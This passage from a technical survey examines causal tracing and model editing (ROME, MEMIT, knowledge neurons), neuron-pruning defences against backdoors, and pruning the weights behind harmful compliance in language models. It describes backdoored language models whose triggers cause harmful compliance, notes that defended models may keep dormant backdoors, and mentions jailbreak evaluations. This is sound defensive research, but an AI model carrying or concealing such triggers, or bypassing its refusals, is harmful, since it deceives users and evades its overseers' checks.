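where C records which activations tend to occur together in a sample of Wikipedia. For any other key x, the output moves by r(v − Wk), where r = (kᵀC⁻¹x)/(kᵀC⁻¹k). For the Space Needle itself, r is 1 and the output becomes v. For a subject with r = 0.1, the output moves a tenth as far in the same direction. All changes lie along this one direction, which is why mathematicians call the update "rank-one". C⁻¹ keeps r small for keys that are common in ordinary text.

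Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts. After an edit, GPT-2 XL ranked the new answer above the old one every time on the edited statement and 96.4 percent of the time on rephrasings. On prompts about similar subjects, whose answers shouldn't change, it ranked the correct answer higher 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing and 40.4 percent after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer.

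*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extends ROME to thousands of facts with MEMIT, an editor that spreads the change over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new key to retrieve exactly the new value, while MEMIT finds the best compromise across all the new facts.

By default, ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, because tracing effects averaged over many facts are large around that layer. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every layer of GPT-2 XL, edits generalized best in the middle layers, roughly where tracing effects were largest. They took this as confirmation that those layers store the facts.

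### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact predicts where an edit to that fact will work. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one with ROME at nine different layers. Their main measure, the rewrite score, is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.2 to 0.6, the score is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

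Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet edits to these facts worked too. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor could explain:

| Information used | Variance explained |
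|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The 94.7 percent figure makes ROME seem more sensitive to the choice of layer than it is. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the explained variance must come from the difference between the last layer and the others. Scores this high also leave little variance for tracing to explain, but tracing accounted for only about 2 percent of even the variance that remained within layers. The conclusion also held for rephrased prompts, prompts about similar subjects, a second dataset and GPT-2 XL.

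Perhaps inserting a false fact is the wrong test, because the traced layer holds the true fact. Hase and colleagues therefore added four editing tasks that are closer to what tracing measures. The table describes them, using the Space Needle as an example.

| Task | Prompt | What the edit should do |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Normal | Make "Paris" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Make the answer from the noisy run more likely |
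| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Seattle" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Seattle" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noise added to the subject | Make "Seattle" more likely |

They tested all five tasks with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. The choice of edited layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain than before. Tracing explained about 3 more percentage points for fact forcing with fine-tuning, and no more than about 1.5 elsewhere. The 3-point gain is statistically significant, but fact forcing has little practical use, and even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using tracing to choose one. The erasure result matters more for unlearning, and it shows that knowing where tracing locates a fact hardly helped to suppress it.

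Hase and colleagues suggest that ROME works anyway because each layer adds to a running total, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what others contribute. Suppose layer 18 adds 3 to the margin by which "Seattle" beats "Paris". An edit at layer 6 that subtracts 8 makes "Paris" win by 5, although layer 18 still supports "Seattle". They write that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so.

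Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing a fact should not help in choosing among those layers. The two groups disagree about how surprising it would be for the layers to be interchangeable in this way. Meng and colleagues cite research in which reordering a transformer's layers did little harm, while Hase and colleagues cite research in which it did a lot.

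### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts in individual neurons instead of layers. They used BERT, a model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They scored each neuron with integrated gradients. For a neuron with activation w, the score is

w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

where P′ is the gradient of the right answer's probability with respect to that neuron's activation. In practice they add up 20 steps. They keep neurons that score at least a fifth of the highest score on a prompt, then discard those that don't recur across most rewordings of the fact. This is meant to exclude neurons that respond to the wording.

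Because this formula changes only one neuron at a time, the integral equals the probability at the neuron's normal activation minus the probability at zero activation. The score is therefore the effect of ablating that neuron alone, so a neuron scores 0 if other neurons fully compensate for its loss.

The method found about four neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 percent. Zeroing neurons chosen for high activation lowered that probability by only 1.5 percent. To change a fact, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's vector from the neurons' output weights and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4 percent of cases, but never when they edited random neurons.

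This random control is weak because a neuron's output weights affect the model in proportion to its activation. If a random neuron is almost inactive on the prompt, writing "Paris" into its output weights has almost no effect, whatever the neuron normally does. Editing equally active neurons would be a better comparison.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* In BERT, the search selected the same neuron for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a plural noun. Suppressing that neuron made plural words less likely, but it had the same effect on "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns but isn't plural itself. The neuron seems to track which words occur together more than a grammatical rule. Suppressing grammar neurons changed at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices between right and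 wrong forms. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66 and 47.86 percent of the time.

ROME's edits succeeded far more often but didn't extend to closely related statements. After an edit that replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" as the person to see about a toothache, GPT-2 XL still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, it continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. Part of this dispute is about what counts as knowledge. Finding grammar in a few neurons also doesn't show that facts are stored elsewhere. The failures on related statements are stronger evidence, since they suggest that the edit changed one way the model reaches an answer and left others intact.

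### What a successful edit shows

In the example with layers 6 and 18, the edit succeeded at a layer that didn't hold the fact. An edit can also fail at a place that does hold it, for example because the change was too weak or because self-repair restored the old answer. Editing knowledge neurons may therefore have worked poorly because the editing method was crude, and ROME may have worked well because its method is powerful.

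*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines an existing method for making a seven-billion-weight model answer more truthfully. The method trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, picks the 16 heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones, and shifts those activations towards the true side. Applying the same method to random heads worked much worse (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). By the usual standards, this is good evidence that truthfulness is localized in the 16 heads.

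They then replaced the fixed shift with the best edit they could find by training, still confined to the chosen heads. This worked about as well as fine-tuning without that restriction. But training edits at 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched the unrestricted fine-tuning, although none had scored highly on the probes.

The first random control was misleading because the same activations determined both which heads to choose and how to shift them. Heads where the probe found little difference between true and false answers also got poor estimates of the direction to shift. The chosen location can therefore outperform random ones simply because the edit suits it better, so a fair test needs the best available edit at each location. Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness rather than single facts, and the probed heads kept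 a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, but their result shows that a successful edit alone is not enough to infer a location.

An edit can leave the old fact in the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, trained a single mask on 3,000 edits to different facts. The mask zeroes the same positions in the edited matrix, whichever fact was edited. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10 percent of the matrix made the model again rank the original answer above the new one for 82 percent of ROME edits outside the mask's training set. Across three models and both ROME and MEMIT, the figure ranged from 68 to 82 percent.

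Holmov and colleagues argue that the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, which later attention layers focus on at the expense of the original fact. In GPT-2 XL, the false answers had an average probability of 0.87 after editing with ROME, while the true answers had averaged only 0.045 before it. When the mask was active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent. Holmov and colleagues call the masked weights necessary for edits to succeed, which is too strong because more than a third of edits still worked. The return of the old answers is good evidence that many edits suppress a fact without overwriting it, but it doesn't show where the facts are stored. They could be in other layers or in the 90 percent of the matrix that the mask left alone.

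### Information in activations and weights to rewrite

Hase and colleagues defend tracing by saying that finding where activations carry information about a fact is a different problem from finding which weights to change. The two locations could easily differ. A layer may carry the word "Seattle" only because an earlier layer supplied it, and a good place to intervene may be a layer where the fact hasn't yet appeared.

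If this defence is right, different ways of locating a fact should agree even where they fail to predict editing success. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in Dream but not in LLaDA, two models that generate text by filling in blanks. In both models, tracing agreed closely with a gradient score and with ablating MLPs. The correlation between tracing and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. The methods do seem to measure something real about recall, but whether that helps in choosing where to edit depends on the model.

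However, rewording a prompt can change the location that tracing finds. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed "Seattle" at layer 18 for a prompt in which the Space Needle "is located in downtown", and at layer 14 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three prompts about the Eiffel Tower gave layers 12, 16 and 20. These are only a few examples, and information might well reach a model's activations at different depths for different sentences. But the weights are the same for every prompt, so a location that changes with the wording can't be the one place where the weights store the fact.

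Under this defence, tracing still describes how a model processes a prompt but no longer supports the original claim about storage. Knowing which weights hold a fact might not help editors much either, since planted knowledge was no easier to unlearn through the weights that had learned it. Location may matter more for how long a change lasts. Hase and colleagues measured the model's answers only immediately after an edit, whereas Guo and colleagues found that editing the layers that look up a fact made the old answer harder to recover by retraining. Comparing tracing effects with how easily a mask or further training reverses each edit would test this directly.

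### Choosing a layer in recent editors

Many editing methods still use tracing. For example, *Moir* (2026) edits the six neighbouring layers with the largest total tracing effect in each model. The effects are averaged over many facts, and Hase and colleagues' results on individual facts don't rule out choosing layers this way.

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) edited facts at every layer of three models, then compared using the best layer for each fact with using the best single layer for all of them. On one set of questions, LLaMA2-7B produced the new answer with 96.9 percent accuracy using the best layer for each fact and 96.7 percent using a single layer. The gap was larger for Gemma3-12B on the WikiBio dataset, at 93.0 and 85.4 percent. These gaps overstate the benefit of choosing a layer for each fact, because the best of many results is partly due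 to chance.

The layer that tracing picked for Gemma3-12B on WikiBio reached only 68.2 percent. Datta and colleagues propose choosing the layer with gradients instead. For each layer, they multiply the gradient for the old answer by the gradient for the new one, weight by weight, and add up the products over a sample of facts. The total is large when the two gradients point in similar directions. In GPT-2 XL, the layer with the largest total scored better overall than the one tracing picked in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and editor, though the average gain was only about 2 percent. Tracing still beat choosing layers at random, so it helps somewhat in choosing one layer for a whole model.

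Other recent results also show small or mixed benefits from using tracing to choose where to edit. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits succeeded 95.2 percent of the time in layers chosen by tracing and 94.8 percent in the last three layers. The traced layers did better on a stricter test of generalization, scoring 75.0 against 70.9, but worse on a strict test of whether edits left other knowledge unchanged. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to tracing, reporting better and more specific edits at the layers and words with larger tracing effects. Like Meng and colleagues, it compares a few locations using averages.

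There may be no single best layer to edit, because the best choice depends on what an editor wants to preserve. *LSTMem* (2026) edited the first, middle and last eight layers of a 24-layer model separately. Editing later layers gave better recall of the new facts but disturbed existing knowledge much more, and editing the middle layers gave the best balance. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) cites several studies in which editing later layers, including their attention, worked better than editing early MLPs. It also warns that current edits often change a model's answers without giving it a fact it can reason from.

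## Removing backdoors by pruning neurons

A researcher tracing or editing a fact starts with a prompt that elicits it. A defender who suspects that a downloaded model has a backdoor usually can't do the same, because only the attacker knows the trigger. The defender has the model and a small set of ordinary "clean" examples, and must use scores computed on those examples to find the neurons behind a behaviour that none of them triggers.

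Most of the research is on image classifiers, where a "neuron" usually means a whole filter. Researchers judge a defence by the model's accuracy on clean inputs and by the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer.

### Neurons that stay quiet on clean inputs

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, relied on an earlier finding that triggers activate neurons which are otherwise dormant. A network that learns a second behaviour without getting worse at the first must have spare capacity, they reasoned, and the backdoor probably uses it. Their defence has four steps:

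1. Run the network on clean examples and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete neurons one at a time, starting with the least active.
3. Stop when accuracy on clean examples has fallen by a chosen amount.
4. Train the pruned network briefly on clean examples.

The first three steps of Fine-Pruning could also be used to shrink a model. Pruning with harmless calibration data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, and Fine-Pruning tries to use the same effect to remove a backdoor.

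Liu and colleagues tested it on three attacks. In the first, a face recognizer identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. In the second, a noise pattern made a speech recognizer label each digit as the next one up. In the third, a sticky note on a traffic sign made a detector misclassify the sign. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Attack | No defence | Pruning only | Training only | Both |
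|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise pattern | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Sticky note | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

The sticky-note attack is harder to stop because it succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. Training alone often fails because a neuron that never activates on clean examples has zero gradient on them, so its weights don't change.

The first neurons deleted contributed to neither the clean task nor the backdoor. Attack success dropped sharply after 68 to 82 percent of the layer's neurons had been deleted, and clean accuracy began to fall at about that point or later. A defender can't see the drop in attack success, so the accuracy limit in step 3 is a guess about when to stop.

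### Scores that infer a backdoor from clean data

Suppose one neuron outputs c, which measures some ordinary feature of a picture, and another outputs c + 3t, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. On clean pictures both neurons output c. If their outgoing weights are also the same, they have the same mean activation, the same gradient with respect to that activation and the same ablation effect on those pictures. Any score computed from only those three measurements is therefore the same for both neurons, even though only the second responds to the trigger. A defender needs more information to identify the second neuron, and later methods try different kinds.

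Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for neurons that a small change to the network can activate. They scaled each neuron's incoming weights and bias up or down by as much as 40 percent, choosing the changes that most reduced accuracy on clean images. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron's weighted inputs sum to 0.8 on a clean image and its bias is −1. The total is −0.2, so the neuron outputs 0. Raising the weights by 40 percent and shrinking the bias by 40 percent gives 1.12 − 0.6 = 0.52, which activates the neuron. If that neuron promotes the attacker's class, the network may now choose that class without any trigger.

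When Wu and Wang perturbed two backdoored networks, most of the resulting mistakes were predictions of the attacker's class, which wasn't true of a normal network. Their method learns a number between 0 and 1 for every neuron, so that the network classifies clean images well both with and without the harmful perturbation. It then deletes the neurons whose numbers are below a threshold. A ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so 500 clean images were enough to learn these numbers. Across six attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 97.6 to 1.2 percent. Fine-Pruning reduced it to 21.3 percent with the same 500 images.

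However, normal networks have sensitive neurons too, and Wu and Wang suspect that some of the neurons their method deletes have nothing to do with the backdoor. In one test, they searched for the worst perturbation using either one step or ten. With ten steps, the method deleted more neurons (296 rather than 233), but attack success was 31 percent rather than 0.5 percent. When perturbations were limited to 10 percent, ten steps worked much better than one, with attack success of 0.9 percent rather than 65 percent. A defender without the trigger can't measure attack success. Wu and Wang suggest choosing the settings on a known backdoor, but this only helps if the same settings also work on the unknown one.

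Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, also needed only 500 clean images. Their method makes the network forget its normal task, and then examines how it recovers:

1. Train the network to get the clean images wrong, until it does no better than guessing.
2. Freeze the weights, attach a multiplier between 0 and 1 to each filter, and train only the multipliers to get the same images right again.
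3. Return to the original network and delete the filters whose multipliers ended up near 0.

After step 1, the network tends to assign every clean image to the attacker's class, so the defender also learns which class the attacker chose. Li, Lyu and colleagues think step 2 forces the network to reuse backdoor neurons to make up for lost clean features. A simpler explanation is that turning down the filters that favour the attacker's class is an easy way to classify the images correctly. Step 2 has to make coarser adjustments than step 1, because a network that could adjust every weight would undo the forgetting. When both steps used equally fine adjustments, the backdoor's features hardly changed. Skipping step 1 left attack success as high as before.

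Across twelve attacks, the forgetting method cut the average attack success rate from 96.3 to 5.0 percent, compared with 14.2 percent for Adversarial Neuron Pruning and 56.5 percent for Fine-Pruning. Much of the difference between the forgetting method and Adversarial Neuron Pruning came from one attack whose features closely resemble those of clean images. On that attack, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which scores neurons by their sensitivity to perturbation, left a success rate of 74.8 percent, and the forgetting method left 1.8 percent. But using more clean data with the forgetting method could reduce accuracy. For two attacks whose triggers cover the whole image, clean accuracy fell from nearly 90 percent to below 30 percent when the defender used 5,000 clean images. The researchers suggest that the method then confuses the trigger with ordinary features and deletes clean neurons.

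### Filters that are too large for their job

*Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Jiang and Yi, 2024) uses the size of a neuron's weights to help identify backdoor neurons. Weight decay, a common part of training, shrinks weights that don't help to lower the loss, so a filter's magnitude should roughly match its importance. In the earlier example, the two neurons are equally useful on clean data, but the first, with incoming weights of 1 and 0, has a magnitude of 1, while the second, with incoming weights of 1 and 3, has a magnitude of about 3.2.

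To check for this pattern in real networks, Li, Jiang and Yi deleted filters one at a time from networks with known backdoors and measured the loss on clean and on triggered images. Most of the backdoor filters were larger than clean filters of the same importance. Their method learns which filters it can turn down with little loss of clean accuracy, and favors turning down large ones. Because some attacks produce small backdoor filters, the method first weakens the clean filters so that the backdoor filters stand out. It also protects the filters that clean accuracy depends on most.

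Deleting 30 filters per network, using 500 clean images, lowered the average success rate of ten attacks from about 99 to 4.0 percent. Two sophisticated attacks still succeeded 20 and 10 percent of the time. In the same tests, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning left an average success rate of 5.8 percent when calculated from the individual results, though the paper's table gives 7.6. The gap between the methods is small.

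Excess magnitude does not prove that a weight belongs to a backdoor. The weight of 3 might detect something harmless that the clean images don't contain. Excess magnitude also seems to be a weaker clue when the attacker poisons little of the training data. Against a backdoor that shifted every class to the next one, pruning reduced attack success from 90 to 0.8 percent when 2,500 images were poisoned, but only from 64 to 44 percent when 250 were. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning also does worse when at most 1 percent of the training data is poisoned, because the backdoor's features are then easier to confuse with clean ones.

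### Catching some triggered inputs

A defender whose model is already under attack may be able to score the backdoor directly. *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (Guan, Liang and He, 2023) assumes the defender has about 100 unlabelled images, some of which contain the trigger. The method first guesses which images contain it. It then estimates how much each neuron contributes to attack success on the suspect images and to accuracy on the whole batch, using Shapley values averaged over 40 random orders of deletion. The network's original predictions serve as labels. The method deletes neurons that contribute a lot to attack success but little to accuracy.

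This comparison resembles the one between a forget set and a retain set, and it depends on sorting the images correctly. On a VGG19 network, an existing detector often failed to identify the triggered images, and after pruning, attacks still succeeded 65.6 percent of the time on average. With the researchers' own detector, the average was 2.6 percent. Both cases used the same method to score neurons, so a good importance score was of little use when the examples didn't represent the behaviour.

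The table gives average results from the paper that introduced each method, with accuracy on clean inputs in the last column.

| Method | Clue to the backdoor | Data used | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Low activation on clean inputs | Clean examples | 92.0% → 10.3% | 93.9% → 94.6% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Sensitivity to perturbation | 500 clean images | 97.6% → 1.2% | 94.0% → 92.5% |
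| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | Low multiplier after forgetting and recovery | 500 clean images | 96.3% → 5.0% | 93.5% → 92.2% |
| Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning | Large size for its importance | 500 clean images | 99.4% → 4.0% | 92.9% → 92.2% |
| Shapley values (with the researchers' own detector) | Contribution to the attack | About 100 mixed images | 88.2% → 2.3% | 92.3% → 89.7% |

We can't rank the methods by these figures, because the attacks and networks differ. Results vary widely between papers even for the same defence against the same attack. BadNets, one of the oldest attacks, puts a small patch in the corner of a picture. Four papers, each promoting a competing method, tested Fine-Pruning against it on the same image dataset. The attack's success rate after Fine-Pruning was 5 percent in Wu and Wang's tests, 15 and 25 percent in the next two papers, and 52 percent in Guan and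 colleagues'.

The main comparisons also leave out random masks of the same size. Wu and Wang did try a mask learned without the perturbation step. It also removed the backdoor once they deleted more than 5 percent of the neurons, but clean accuracy dropped much more than with the perturbation step. The perturbation score was therefore mainly better at sparing useful neurons. More than one mask also seems to work. Against BadNets, Adversarial Neuron Pruning deleted 94 neurons and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning deleted 41, and both left attack success below 1 percent.

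### Neurons that do both jobs

All these methods need at least some neurons that matter for the backdoor and little else. But when Li, Jiang and Yi deleted filters one at a time, some deletions raised the loss on both clean and triggered images. They call these filters "hybrid" and assume that each contains some weights for the backdoor and others for the normal task. They didn't test this assumption, and a single weight could serve both.

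Liu and colleagues had already shown that the two behaviours can use the same neurons. They built versions of their three networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same ones. In the face recognizer, pruning by activation then lowered attack success only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23 percent. Training on clean examples updates neurons that are active on clean inputs, but by itself it worked better than it had in the original networks against only one of the three attacks. It left the sticky note with a success rate of 42 percent, compared with 92 percent after the same training in the original network. The noise pattern still succeeded 52 percent of the time, slightly more than the original 44 percent, and the sunglasses backdoor disappeared in both versions. Pruning and training together cut the success rate of the noise pattern to 0 and that of the sticky note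 to 37 percent.

Sharing can also arise in ordinary training. Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019), in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained networks to recognize malicious internet traffic and planted a backdoor that made such traffic look normal. Pruning the least active neurons in the first layer, the last layer or every layer didn't remove the backdoor at all. They also tried counting how often a neuron was active instead of how strongly, and ruled out two features of the training as the cause of the failure. Brief training on clean data didn't help much either, and it took more computation than training a new network. Of many combinations of pruning and training, only those that pruned the first layer alone noticeably weakened the backdoor.

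Bachl and colleagues then measured how closely each neuron's activation tracked the presence of the trigger. If the network had separate backdoor neurons, the correlations should have been close to either 0 or 1, but many were in between. They conclude that most neurons serve both the backdoor and normal classification. The correlations fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because a neuron's activation can change with the trigger without affecting the network's output. Ablating neurons and measuring the effect on traffic with and without the trigger would be a more direct test.

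The same researchers had more success with random forests, which classify an input by passing it through many decision trees to a final "leaf" in each. When they deleted the leaves that clean traffic rarely or never reached, they removed the backdoor almost entirely on one dataset, and accuracy stayed above 99 percent even with 90 percent of the leaves gone. An input either reaches a leaf or doesn't, so a backdoor can easily end up in leaves that clean inputs rarely reach. On the other dataset, some normal traffic had the irregularity used as the trigger, and about 30 percent of the backdoor's effect remained.

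Pruning recently failed on spiking networks, whose neurons send brief pulses over time instead of a single number. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors triggered by a change in the timing of the input. The attack was "clean-label": the poisoned training examples kept their correct labels. For six combinations of dataset and network, the researchers deleted the neurons that fired least on clean data until accuracy had fallen by 4 percentage points. Attack success didn't change in three combinations. In the others it fell by 12, 25 and 28 points, but the last two averages have standard errors of 14 and 27 points across three training runs, so those two drops may be mostly chance.

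Riaño and colleagues explain that the network has to learn a clean-label trigger with neurons it already uses for normal examples, so no dormant backdoor neurons form. This may be right for their spiking networks, but correct labels can't be the whole reason. In Wu and Wang's tests, Fine-Pruning worked best against the two clean-label attacks, leaving success rates of 3.4 and 0.3 percent. Those tests included training after pruning, whereas Riaño and colleagues tested only pruning. They expect that further training would restore accuracy without removing the backdoor. But when Liu and colleagues tested networks that used the same neurons for the backdoor and normal inputs, pruning alone failed, and adding training removed two of the three backdoors. The spiking-network result is therefore good evidence against the dormant-neuron assumption in those networks, but it doesn't show that pruning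 followed by training would fail.

### Backdoors in language models

Ablations can help show where a backdoor operates, but defenders of language models have mostly relied on further training. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a defence on models with seven or eight billion weights. The defence trains two new, known triggers into a suspect model. The unknown trigger then tends to produce the same response as the new ones, and a second round of training replaces that response with normal answers. Average attack success fell to about 4 percent. The defence doesn't select any neurons or heads, so its success isn't evidence that the backdoor is localized in particular ones.

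To understand how the backdoor works, Lin and colleagues ablated attention heads one at a time by making each head spread its attention evenly over the preceding text, so it could no longer pick out particular words. In one model, a phrase stating the current year made the model begin its answers with "Aha". In the layer where ablation had the largest effect, ablating a single head reduced this behaviour by 40 percent on average.

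Despite its size, this drop is weak evidence that the head belongs to the backdoor, because the drop was nearly the same for every head in the layer, ranging from 39.8 to 43.2 percent. These can't be separate contributions, since any three would add up to more than 100 percent. The backdoor may need all the heads working together, or almost any disturbance in that layer may be enough to stop a fragile response. In either case, the score identifies a sensitive layer but is little help in choosing which head to remove.

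The experiment also didn't test untriggered inputs, so it can't show that the ablation affects only the backdoor. An ablation that garbled every answer would also stop the model from saying "Aha", and would count as a success. Results from a second model are somewhat better evidence. There the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, and the researchers counted an attack as successful unless the answer contained a refusal phrase. Garbled text would usually count as a successful attack, so a drop in attack success means that refusals came back. Ablating heads in two layers reduced attack success by 97 percent on average, compared with 19 to 28 percent in three other layers. But an ablation might also make the model refuse harmless requests, and only a test on such requests could rule this out.

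The most sensitive layers changed after Lin and colleagues trained their own triggers into the models. In the "Aha" model, the most sensitive layer moved from layer 18 to layer 4, and ablating one head there reduced the effect of the original trigger by 94 percent on average. Lin and colleagues infer that the old and new backdoors now share a pathway. However, the original trigger now tended to produce the defenders' response instead of "Aha", so the ablations before and after this training may have measured different behaviours. The new response could depend on layer 4 while the weights that produced the old one remain largely intact. A model can pass the usual tests after a defence and still contain a dormant backdoor.

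A head could also be necessary for a backdoor because the trigger uses an ability the model already had. Suppose a trigger makes a model switch from English to French. The planted part might be only a small link between the trigger and the heads that normally keep the model writing in French. Ablating those heads would stop the backdoor, so they would score high, but it would also damage ordinary French and leave the planted link in place. To check whether a head serves only the backdoor, a researcher could run the same ablation on French prompts without the trigger. If it does, the ablation should not affect the model's output on those prompts.

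## Locating harmful compliance and refusal in language models

In one of the backdoored models described above, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. A language model without a backdoor may also comply once someone gets around its refusals, because it learned to write harmful text from its training data and safety training mostly taught it to refuse. Deleting the weights that produce harmful answers could help in these models too. The best evidence that this is possible comes from Orgad and colleagues, whose procedure was the first example in the opening section.

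### A signed score for harmful answers

For harmful answers, Orgad and colleagues use the signed version of the weight-times-gradient score, averaged over 412 requests and answers. The mask can include only weights with negative scores, because deleting those should make the harmful answers less likely.

For ordinary answers they use absolute values, because a weight with a large effect in either direction may be worth protecting. In an eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, they protected the top 0.07 percent of weights for ordinary answers and drew the mask from the top 0.004 percent for harmful ones. The final mask contained at most about 0.001 percent of the weights, so even in this favourable case, most of the weights that scored highest for harmful answers must also have been on the protected list, which means the model uses them for other things too.

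The scores also worked much better when the examples were plain text than when they included the markers that chat models use to separate the user's words from their own. Orgad and colleagues suspect that when the markers are included, the score picks out weights that process them.

### How much pruning removed

They tested the pruned models on requests from a different dataset, using several general jailbreaks. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving a high score only if the answer complied with the request and was specific enough to be useful. Against one family of jailbreaks, pruning lowered the average score by more than 99 percent in Llama and in two Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights. Against another, it lowered the score by more than 92 percent in the Qwen models but only 44 percent in Llama.

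A score can fall because the model refuses more often, not because it has become worse at writing harmful answers, so the stricter test also disables refusals. In that test, pruning lowered Llama's score on the new requests from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. The models often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of a usable answer. On requests from the same source as the scoring examples, the best masks removed 92 to 97 percent of the harmfulness while lowering accuracy on trivia questions by no more than 10 points. The two sets of results aren't exactly comparable, because the second takes the best of many masks, but they suggest that pruning removes much less of the ability on unfamiliar requests.

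Orgad and colleagues computed masks from one category of harm, such as malware, and tested them on another, such as privacy violations. They first removed examples that belonged to both, such as malware that steals personal data. Masks from any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in the others. The masks for different categories had many weights in common, but shared almost none with a mask for trivia questions.

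Pruned models could still recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, though not as well as before. Llama called 32 percent of harmless requests harmful, up from 2 percent. The quality of Qwen 14B's explanations fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a five-point scale. The pruned models refused almost every request to explain a harm, so the researchers had to get around refusals to measure this.

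For refusals, five to seven neighbouring layers were enough to account for the whole effect of a mask. For harmful answers, deleting only the masked weights in the first half of the layers, or only those in the second half, never reproduced the full effect. Harmful answers therefore seem to depend on a small number of weights spread over much of the network.

### Two controls and a comparison with factual knowledge

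Orgad and colleagues used a more careful random control than most of the studies described so far. In every weight matrix, they deleted as many random weights as the mask contained there, matched to the mask's weights by magnitude. This changed neither harmful answers nor general abilities, so the number of deleted weights, their magnitudes and their distribution over layers can't explain the mask's effect.

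Random deletion is also an easy control to beat, because deleting one weight in 100,000 at random rarely affects a large model. The random weights weren't matched to the chosen ones by the size of their inputs, so the chosen weights might be unusually influential in general. The small loss of other abilities is evidence against this, because deleting such weights should have done more damage.

In the other control, they kept the weights in the mask and deleted the same number from just below it in the ranking. This also reduced harmful answers, but less than deleting the mask did. The difference was modest in Llama and large in the Qwen models, and it grew as the attacks became stronger. The order near the top of the ranking is therefore informative, but the mask isn't unique, because deleting weights outside it can have part of the same effect.

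To test whether the method would isolate any ability it was applied to, they tried it on factual knowledge, using 1,000 trivia questions. As trivia accuracy fell, the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion. They conclude that the clean separation is a property of harmful answers and not of the method.

This comparison is lopsided, though, because a harmful answer needs facts to be usefully specific, while answering a trivia question doesn't require willingness to cause harm. Deleting factual knowledge should therefore lower the harmfulness score even if facts are stored in separate weights from harmful compliance. Another narrow behaviour, such as writing in rhyme, would make a better comparison.

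### Side effects and recovery

Pruning's clearest side effect was on responses to harmless questions near topics that models learn to refuse. The table shows responses to ordinary requests for financial advice before and after pruning.

| Model | Long answers | Apologies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4% → 12.1% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.7% → 93.3% | 0% → 73.0% | 0% → 1.4% |
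| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.8% → 89.7% | 0% → 45.9% | 0% → 0.5% |

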